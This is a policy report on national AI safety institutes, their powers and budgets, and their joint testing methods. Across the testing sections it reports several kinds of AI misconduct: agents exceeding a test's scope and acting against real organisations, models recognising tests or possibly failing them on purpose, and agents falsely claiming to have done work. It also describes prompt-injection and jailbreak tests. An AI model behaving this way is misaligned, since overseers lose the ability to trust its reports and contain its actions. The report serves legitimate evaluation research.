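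The letter is a different kind of evidence from Zero Energy. AISI watched the Astra models break into a network, but it depends largely on Anthropic and OpenAI to learn how much of their research is automated. Its directors made a judgement about the future based on three years of their own testing and on what the companies and independent researchers shared.

Burnham acted on the judgement at once, though none of the government's steps obliges developers to do anything. Besides proposing the four guardrails for the G20, the prime minister created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. 10 Downing Street announced that Britain would share AISI's expertise with other countries, asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation of their models. AISI is preparing draft voluntary standards for monitoring frontier models, for openness about automated research and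 for managing risks.

It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. Burnham had phoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter was dated. A cyberattack had also recently forced part of Britain's work and pensions ministry offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* cites a commentator who thought it took both the attack and the letter to seriously worry the prime minister. In the summer, AI had seemed marginal to the new government.

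### What a test cannot show

A failed attempt proves little about what a model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but it might have done so with better scaffolding or more time. Successes stay informative for longer, because once a model has broken into a network, testers know it is capable of doing so, though they may not know how often it would succeed.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. AISI found that one agent worked out the institute's name despite AISI's initial countermeasures, inferred who a human operator was, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. Recognition is a greater problem in tests of honesty than in tests of skill, because a model that knows Zero Energy is a simulation still needs skill to get the password hash. But a model could fail a test of skill on purpose, which is one more reason to distrust failures.

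An institute can have little time between getting a model and having to report on it. For Kimi K3, it had a week at most. The median GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours, so twelve runs one after another would take about three weeks. Testers can run several at once, but someone still has to read what the model did.

The second is the time it takes to build the test. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports AISI's estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time it was used. A test that a model passes every time can measure little except cost and speed, so AISI already needs a harder one.

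Rare behaviour is also difficult to catch simply because it appears in few test runs, as a test in July 2026 illustrates. AISI was running a cybersecurity challenge with access to the open internet and some safety filters off, to see the models' full capabilities. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems. Agents had gone beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations, including a software project. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 such runs out of 122, across several models, and says the institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

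That is about 8% of runs. If every run carried the same risk, a tester who stopped after 12 would have had a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Much rarer behaviour is very hard to find. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000. A tester who reads 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of finding it, but if the public holds a million conversations a day, it will happen about ten times daily.

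AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off and separately monitored the models to keep them within the limits of the test. Working offline protects the public, but it makes the test less realistic, because a real attacker can look things up and download tools. It also prevents testers from seeing how a model would treat strangers online. In the United States, ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that the centre and two security agencies issued for incidents during training and evaluation, such as confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work.

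A test before public release may come too late. According to Inc. Russia, AISI's directors warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Governments could therefore learn of new abilities long after the developer has begun to rely on them. OpenAI was testing agents internally when they broke into Hugging Face in July.

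## What powers, mandate and money an institute should have

If a developer keeps its strongest model for internal use, most AI safety institutes can only ask to see it. Of the eleven bodies below, only the EU's AI Office can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses.

The bodies also differ greatly in size. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the American centre has about $15 million for 2026, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million government loan. The British institute has more than three times the staff and almost six times the money, which would be just under $90 million. Figures in the table are for 2025 or 2026 unless another year is shown, and a dash marks a missing figure.

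| Body | Legal basis | Parent | Budget | Staff | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: AI Security Institute | No statute | Cabinet Office | Just under $90m a year | Over three times the American figure | Tests |
| United States: CAISSI, formerly CAISI | No statute | Commerce Department, inside NIST | About $15m | – | Tests; drafts voluntary standards |
| EU: AI Office | AI Act | European Commission | – | Over 125 | Tests and regulates |
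| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Government decision | Several ministries, inside a public IT agency | – | – | Tests; writes guidance |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Government designation | Digital ministry, inside a university centre | Part of a S$50m programme begun in 2022 | – | Tests; does research |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Science ministry, inside a research institute | – | About 30 planned for 2025 | Tests; does research |
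| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Government programme | Innovation ministry | C$50m over five years from 2024 | – | Funds and does research; tests |
| France: INESIA | Government decision | Prime minister's security secretariat and economy ministry | – | Drawn from member bodies | Coordinates existing bodies, which test |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Government decision | Industry department | A$29.9m to set it up | – | Tests; advises regulators |
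| India: AI Safety Institute | Part of the IndiaAI Mission | Electronics and IT ministry | – | – | Coordinates university research |
| China: AI Safety and Development Association | No statute | No single ministry | – | – | Coordinates institutes, some of which test |

The budgets are only roughly comparable. The American figure leaves out at least $55 million that Congress set aside for NIST's other work on measuring AI, which *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) lists separately. The EU's staff includes people who work on industrial policy and don't test models.

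A country can have an institute without being able to test frontier models. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), co-led by Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Most did fairly well on institutions but worse on technical evaluation, verification and accountability.

### The EU's legal duty and the American voluntary framework

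The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition. It must also test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The AI Office can demand documents, carry out its own evaluation of the model, using the source code if necessary, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the Act's timetable, the Office has also had the power since 2 August 2026 to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

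The Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Developers do the first round of testing themselves, and the Office steps in when their documents are insufficient or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. A cooperative developer may therefore show an unreleased model to testers in Washington or London before anyone in Brussels examines it.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 makes cooperation voluntary for AI developers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design a classified way to measure models' cyber abilities. They would also set the threshold above which a model is "covered". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.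 A draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Some officials had earlier compared their plans to the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The order rules this out because it authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*.

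The White House finished the framework by early August. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, it tests only for hacking ability, so a model dangerous only in biology would fall outside it. The text was still secret in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part.

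### The case for voluntary access

Supporters of voluntary access can point out that developers have already given testers unreleased models with their safeguards removed, and worked with them in classified settings, without a law requiring it. A company that fears a fine has a reason to let its lawyers decide what it tells testers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the government's review of its Astra model "productive", though companies seldom publicly criticize an office they have to deal with again.

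Voluntary arrangements can also change faster than laws. AISI's hardest hacking test was out of date the first time anyone used it, and a legislature could not replace a test that quickly. But a law can leave the choice of tests to an agency, so this argument is stronger against detailed laws than against laws in general.

Companies also worry that audits could put their trade secrets at risk. NetChoice, an industry group, raised this objection to what it called an "aggressive auditing regime" in one House bill, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

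Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, said that Britain's special access to American models is partly why its government wants to stay aligned with Washington, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. Passing a law that Washington disliked might reduce that access. Jones nevertheless wanted Britain to back mandatory testing and to broker an agreement on it with the United States. A House of Commons committee has asked the companies whether the law should require independent tests before release.

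### The case for a legal duty

Under a voluntary system, developers decide whether their models are tested. AISI had no power to insist when Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model. In a September letter to the US Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations wrote that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits.

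A duty would also protect developers from arbitrary treatment. In June 2026, the month of the voluntary order, the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from public use. It also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. The government could therefore already block a model in practice, and the choice was whether it would do so under published rules. Five Democratic senators argued that this "black-box" process could drive customers to Chinese models, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

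Some developers want the law to bind their competitors too. On 30 November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and for governments to have the power to block unsafe models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he also proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access". Anthropic had already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which is less of a competitive disadvantage if its rivals also have to be careful.

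Anthropic's record on this is mixed. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft might make it even harder, legally, to stop a dangerous release.

### Author's illustration: when voluntary access is enough

In a hypothetical example, five developers are equally likely to have a dangerous fault in their next model. When companies cooperate voluntarily, testers find 80% of the faults in the models they see. If the law requires companies to allow testing, testers see every model but find only 60% of the faults, because lawyers limit what staff tell the testers.

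If four of the five developers volunteer, the testers find 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of all faults, slightly more than under the law. If only three volunteer, they find 48%. Voluntary access does better as long as more than three-quarters of developers take part.

The developer that doesn't volunteer may be the one with the most faults to hide. If it has 40% of the faults, the testers find only 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, of the total, even though the other four volunteer. Developers that do volunteer may also ignore what the testers find. Suppose all five again have equal shares of the faults, but volunteers fix only 80% of the reported faults, while the law requires developers to fix all of them. Voluntary testing then removes 51% of the faults and mandatory testing removes 60%.

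Voluntary access therefore works only if nearly every developer takes part and acts on the findings. Under the August framework, the public cannot check whether developers do either.

### The bills before Congress

As of 4 December 2026, no US federal law required developers to submit models for testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department without overriding stronger state laws. A fourth bill, the American AI Security Act, would assign testing to the NSA.

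| Rule or bill | Who tests | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer; the AI Office if it decides to | Yes, but no approval needed beforehand |
| US framework, August 2026 | Government agencies, if the developer agrees | No |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Yes, for dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Yes; advanced models need approval |
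| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes; models must meet government standards |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Generally, unless the NSA misses its deadline |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to solving the problem AISI's directors raised, that companies use models for months before releasing them. Its evaluators would test a model before the company deployed it internally, and the American centre could limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities. One of its sponsors, the Republican Celeste Maloy, said that developers should "show they've done their homework" first (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, but the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model.

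The bills' sponsors disagree about whether private firms can do the testing. Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, argues that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than an auditing industry that does not yet exist.

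The same analysis warns that a legal gate works only as well as the agency that runs it. Under Gottheimer's bill, for example, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more, but the developer could go ahead if the NSA did not finish in time. Without enough staff to finish its reviews, the NSA would only delay models. If there were no deadline, an overworked agency could hold up harmless models for months.

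The bills' prospects improved with the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, and Trump has resisted anything that could slow the industry. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again.

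For now, Trump prefers "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In September the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord with him on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, and they will aim to have a committee of each board review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Auditors may see more of a company than a government tester does, but the company hires them and can presumably replace them.

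### What changed when "safety" left the names

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, and the Network dropped "safety" from its name in December. The institutes' work changed less than the new names suggest.

The British institute's mandate now stresses fraud and child sexual abuse and leaves out bias and freedom of speech. Loss of control stayed in scope, although the word "security" in its name suggests protection against human attackers. The institute's letter of November 2026 is about AI that builds its own successors, a danger that can arise without an attacker.

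The American centre kept "many of the same functions", according to Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to establish it in law (MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*). It still tests frontier models and has a head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI. It also gained a role in the competition with China. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wanted it to focus on standards.

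Bias is still on the American agenda. NIST also runs a consortium of companies and universities, which had grown to about 280 members before it, too, dropped "safety" from its name. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six task groups, including one on bias and limitations and another on chemical and biological security. It is hard to tell how much this matters because NIST has published no record of the consortium's meetings or results.

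There are good reasons to keep an institute's mandate narrow. An institute with a hundred or so specialists cannot test everything, and few other bodies can handle secret knowledge about weapons. Political parties also disagree sharply about bias and speech, but hardly at all about restricting access to nerve agents, and an institute that one party sees as a censor may not survive a change of government.

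Critics reply that such a mandate leaves out harms that people already suffer. Iyer (2024) recorded this complaint in *From Safety to Innovation*, before Britain or the United States renamed its institute. The World Internet Conference ranks damage to the integrity of information among the three most pressing kinds of AI risk, along with crime and failures of critical systems. Neither Britain nor the United States now lists information integrity as a priority for its institute. For a government whose citizens mostly use foreign models, a test for false medical advice in the local language may be more useful than another test of hacking.

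One way to decide which tests belong to an institute is by what each test requires. Anyone with an account can check a released chatbot for biased answers, so a university or an equality regulator can do it. Testing whether an unreleased model can design a pathogen takes secret knowledge and a version of the model without safeguards. A narrow mandate does little harm if another public body takes on the remaining work and has the money for it. The British and American governments were clearer about what their institutes would stop emphasising than about who would take over that work.

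### Should the tester also be the regulator?

The EU put testing and enforcement in one office, while South Korea separated them. South Korea's AI Basic Act gives its institute a legal basis, but the science ministry enforces the rules.

The American events of 2026 are the best argument for combining the two. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline, and that the centre's head received a briefing on the model's abilities. But the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the tests apparently had little influence on them. Nobody in the government or at the companies was legally obliged to listen to the centre.

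Medical regulation shows what a combined body can do. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, judges accountability by whether an overseer can see what a company does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences. Rost rates the accountability of the FDA's oversight of AI medical devices "strong", because the agency reviews devices before sale, holds public advisory meetings and can order recalls. An institute without powers can see what a company does only if the company lets it in, and it cannot impose consequences. But the ratings are one person's judgement, and most of the roughly 1,250 AI devices the FDA has authorised are narrow systems that its reviewers can still understand. A similar regulator for frontier models would have to assess systems that can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

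As with voluntary access, the first argument for separating an institute from the regulator is that engineers are more likely to show a weakness to someone who will help fix it than to someone who may fine their employer. A regulator that has approved a model also has a reason to play down later evidence against it. The United States keeps its aviation accident investigators separate from the aviation regulator partly so that they can blame the regulator when it is at fault.

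But separation does not guarantee independence. Iyer notes that institutes need good relations with AI companies to get access to their models, and that critics fear "regulatory capture", in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees. An institute that can lose access by publishing bad test results is at least as exposed to capture as a regulator.

Some proposals combine the two approaches. Under the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft, the centre would license independent auditors. Developers would have to use one, but would not have to follow its advice. A stronger version would keep the tester out of enforcement but require the regulator to respond publicly to each serious finding by a fixed date. Companies could then speak fairly freely to the testers, and ministers could not simply ignore the findings.

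### Protecting findings and staff

The American centre has had little protection from politicians. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, while another account puts this in August. A joint assessment with Britain appeared in July, so the halt either began later or was incomplete.

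A legal basis would help, because Congress still has not formally authorised the centre (FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). The draft Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year. A House committee advanced a narrower bill in June (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). That bill would make the centre permanent, but a spending rule limits it to $20 million. It also orders a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to another department, because the Commerce Department's main task is economic growth. None of the package had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

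A statute that keeps an institute open needs further provisions to keep its findings honest. It would have to protect them from ministers by setting a date for publishing each assessment, allowing deletions only for security, and giving the director a fixed term. It could protect them from industry by requiring staff to disclose shares and job offers, and by funding tests from public money or a levy on all developers instead of fees that a company can withhold. Excluding industry experts from the institute would go too far, because few others know how to test a frontier model.

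The British institute has no statute either. Its influence comes from its money, its skill and its closeness to the prime minister, whose AI adviser is also the institute's chief technology officer. This works well while the prime minister is interested, but a successor could quickly end the arrangement.

Staff need protection as well. The Financial Times reported that people at leading AI companies and at the British institute had been off work with stress because they feared the technology was unsafe to release. A confidential way to raise concerns with Parliament, as well as with ministers, would give worried testers an option other than staying silent or resigning.

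## How institutes test models together and set common methods

A law can give an institute access to a model, but other governments can rely on the institute's test results only if they know how it tested the model. Two teams can give the same model the same questions and report scores several points apart. Ten governments have worked on this problem since November 2024 through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network).

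### What the Network does

The members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In its founding statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it then called itself, set four priorities:

- Research: members study the risks and abilities of advanced AI and share the most relevant results.
- Testing: they run joint exercises, share results from their own evaluations and work towards common best practices.
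- Guidance: they look for shared ways to interpret test results.
- Inclusion: they give information and tools to countries at every level of development.

All four include the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member has to share a result it would rather withhold.

The Network had no agreed chair for part of its first year, from the Paris summit of February 2025 until July, according to a summary by the Korea AI Safety Institute. Britain's technology department, DSIT, announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the members had met in San Diego in December 2025, adopted the present name and made Britain the Network Coordinator. The coordinator helps shape the work, but the announcement mentions no power over other members. The new name suits the Network's earlier work, because its joint testing exercises dealt more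 with how to measure a model than with whether any particular model was safe.

In a joint testing exercise, several institutes evaluate the same models to compare and improve their methods. The Network has published three such exercises, and two of its members later ran another on their own.

| Exercise | Models | Test | Who ran the models | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading and general knowledge in 14 languages | United States, Britain, Singapore | Automatic |
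| Second, February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Safeguards in 10 languages | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated one language each | AI judge and people |
| Third, July 2025, fraud and data leaks | Two unnamed agents | 156 tasks in each of 9 languages | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations | Two AI judges and people |
| Third, July 2025, hacking | Two unnamed open models | 119 tasks | Britain, EU, Australia | Automatic |
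| Singapore and South Korea, June 2026 | Three agents | 12 workplace and personal tasks | Both institutes | AI judge with yes-or-no criteria |

The second exercise also had a part on cybersecurity.

### One model, three scores

Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how American, British and Singaporean specialists met every week in October and November 2024. The institutes could test Llama 3.1 405B without an access agreement because Meta had published its weights. At least two of their three tests were probably too easy to tell leading models apart, but the teams accepted this because they wanted to learn how to test together.

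| Test | Singapore | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K), % correct | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0), score out of 100 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

Small differences in method can change a model's score, as happened on the maths test. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one. The teams exchanged their code and logs, read the model's answers together and found two causes. They had set different limits on how much the model could write, and their programs extracted the final answer from the text in different ways.

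Length limits and scoring programs can both turn a right answer into a wrong one. A model that reasons step by step gives its answer last, so if it reaches the length limit first, the answer never appears. A scoring program that expects "18" may also miss the answer if the model writes "eighteen dollars". After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, so about 60% of the errors in its first result came from the test. A government that required 95% would have rejected the model before the correction and accepted the same model afterwards.

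Scores on the reading test, by contrast, differed because the teams prompted the model differently. Some of the test's questions have no answer in the text, which shows whether a model invents one. Britain and Singapore gave the model basic instructions, while the American team had it reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions. The American score was more than 9 points above the British one, though neither team had made a mistake. The British score is closer to what an ordinary user would get and the American score to what the model can do, so reporting only one would mislead a government that needed the other.

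The American team also tested the model in 14 languages. It did much worse in Yoruba and Swahili than in English, but the test's worked examples were all in English, which may have caused part of the gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Safeguards in ten languages

For the second exercise, the members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages, including French, Mandarin Chinese, Telugu and Kiswahili. The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the work and ran the tests in every language. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names Japan and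 Britain as leaders too.

People judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but every language was within about 10 to 15% of the English result. The models did worst on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. On privacy, however, English scored 8 to 14 points below the highest-scoring language.

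The exercise also compared the grades of an AI judge, a third model that scored the answers, with those of human annotators. The two disagreed on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. These rates are about as large as the differences between languages, so a tester who relied on the AI judge alone could easily have ranked the languages wrongly.

The answers the judge most often wrongly accepted began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one prompt, a user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model explained what the test needs and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted this answer because of the warning, but the human annotator rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

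Human judgement also has limits, as most languages had few annotators and the results come from a single run. Law and culture also differ between places that share a language. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers by the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* expired in 2016, so a prompt about infringing that copyright tested nothing. Vij and colleagues conclude that testers should adapt prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally.

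### Agents with simulated tools

The third exercise tested agents' actions instead of models' answers. Each agent could call simulated tools, such as an email program, that had no effect in the real world. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. Some were openly malicious, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The rest were harmless but easy to handle badly, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

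The larger agent passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller one passed 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. These rates are far below those of the second exercise, but the two exercises used different models and tasks and counted failures differently. An agent failed a harmless task if it did something dangerous, refused, or could not use the tools, so a low pass rate reflects incompetence as well as dangerous behavior. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in a refusal or a failure to use the tools.

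Some passes were also doubtful. A few agents copied out a hidden instruction as ordinary text, without obeying it or identifying it as an attack. Others identified their setting as a simulation. One invented a false identity on request and added that people should use such simulations responsibly.

AI judges did worse at grading agents than at grading written answers. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of the tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. When they graded an agent that had to move money from stolen accounts, the judges mistook the task for a harmless one. They were usually more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin.

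France noticed that the judges first had to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew, so it wrote a version without that question. South Korea tested 11 values of "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. It ran each value five times and found no significant effect on safety. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks and judged the answers in Kiswahili. Its role reflects the inclusion priority, although richer members ran the models.

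Britain led the hacking part. The EU's AI Office was one of the three members that ran it, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The three members started from the same settings, with ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and then changed one thing at a time. Most changes made little difference, though the first exercise might have led them to expect large effects. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect. Raising the temperature worsened one model's results but not the other's. The choice of test mattered most, as both models did far worse on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking tasks, than on the 79 easier tasks of Intercode.

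The two exercises conflict less than they seem to, because the largest errors in 2024 came from separately written code, and the 2025 teams agreed on a common set-up before varying anything.

Repeated attempts were more informative. On 57% of the Intercode tasks, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. The figure for the other model was 49%. A model with a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail a single attempt 70% of the time, but it will succeed at least once in ten attempts 97% of the time. This matters for hacking because an attacker can usually try again. The uncertainty about the average success rate shrank little after five attempts, so further attempts may waste money if a tester needs only the average.

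Raising the token limit from 1 million to 5 million hardly helped the models of 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed many times that to solve Zero Energy, so a fixed limit based on the 2025 result would have hidden its ability to do so.

### The same test, built twice

Singapore and South Korea returned to the problem of data leaks in 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 ordinary tasks, such as welcoming a new employee, handling a refund or booking a flight. The risk is that the agent, without anyone attacking it, opens files it does not need or sends the right information to the wrong person.

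The institutes agreed on the tasks and the main features of the set-up, and then each built its own test environment to see whether that changed the findings. Another AI model played the user in both South Korea's and Singapore's versions, but in South Korea's the agent had to decide to ask the user a question, while Singapore's software let the two take turns. If both versions show the same failure, the failure is less likely to come from one team's code.

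They also fixed the scoring. Each task had 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, some for doing the job correctly and others for handling data safely. A judge can answer "No API keys were disclosed in any email" more reliably than "No sensitive information was disclosed", since an API key is a specific kind of password for software. If an agent never got as far as sending the email, the criterion counted as not applicable rather than as a pass, so that agents wouldn't look safe just because they failed to complete the task.

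None of the three agents did every task both correctly and safely. Baek and colleagues found that agents often completed a task but mishandled data along the way, and that some claimed to have done things they had not. The simulated user also caused problems by sometimes swapping roles with the agent. Twelve tasks are too few to rank agents, but they show that a single pass rate hides cases where an agent completes a task unsafely.

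### The guidance of July 2026

After the San Diego meeting, the Network began to write down what it had learned. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points of agreement and five questions on which members had not agreed. Members agreed, for example, that evaluators should state their purpose before they start, report uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. In July, the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026). NAAIMES is the acronym for the Network's new name.

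The document is for third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test models for governments and businesses. It takes them through an evaluation in order:

1. Decide why the test is necessary and define exactly what it should measure.
2. Choose an existing test of suitable difficulty, and check whether models may have seen the questions in training.
3. Fix the procedure. Scoring should always be the same for every model, but instructions may differ if the aim is to find out the most each model can do.
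4. Try out instructions and settings on one set of questions, and report results from another.
5. Start with small runs, then keep full records of the model's version, the settings, the answers and the grading.
6. Read the records for cheating, unintended refusals and signs that the model recognised the test.

Step 4 guards against one of the most common mistakes in elicitation, which is to report the best score from the same questions used to choose the instructions. Suppose an evaluator tries ten sets of instructions on the same 100 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 50% with each set. Chance moves each score by about 5 points. If the ten scores vary independently, the best will average almost 58%, overstating the model's ability by nearly 8 points. On fresh questions, the score would fall back to about 50%.

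NAAIMES therefore suggests using a few questions for first experiments, 70 to 80% of the rest for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final result. In a test of 100 questions, this could leave only 25 for the final result, and a score of 50% would then have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. NAAIMES acknowledges that the number of questions matters more than the percentage, so the rule works best with large tests.

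These steps would have caught most of the problems in the first exercise. Full records would have shown the cut-off answers, and a small trial run could have revealed them before the main test. The guidance also warns that the company hosting a model can weaken it, for instance by storing its weights less precisely, and recommends comparing early results with published ones.

However, the document covers only existing tests in which a program or another model grades the answers. It leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human attacker, and tests of how a model tends to behave. Those tests address the dangers that governments worry about most. The document also gives no advice on interpreting results, although shared interpretation was one of the Network's founding aims. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*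 (2026) promises further guidance, particularly on agents.

### Systems, secrets and small budgets

Individual members answered some of the open questions themselves. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) distinguishes a model from a system, which is the finished product with its filters, documents and tools. It gives the example of invented facts. A general model may give a false historical date, but a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and an agent may pay the wrong refund. A good score on a public test is weak evidence about the risk of either refund error.

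Singapore wants evaluators to access the system as its users do, with the same filters and tools, and to choose tasks from its real work. There is no universal pass mark, so evaluators should name failures that are unacceptable however well the system does otherwise, and compare other results with an earlier version or with human performance. This makes results from different systems hard to compare, which the Singaporean institute lists as an unsolved problem.

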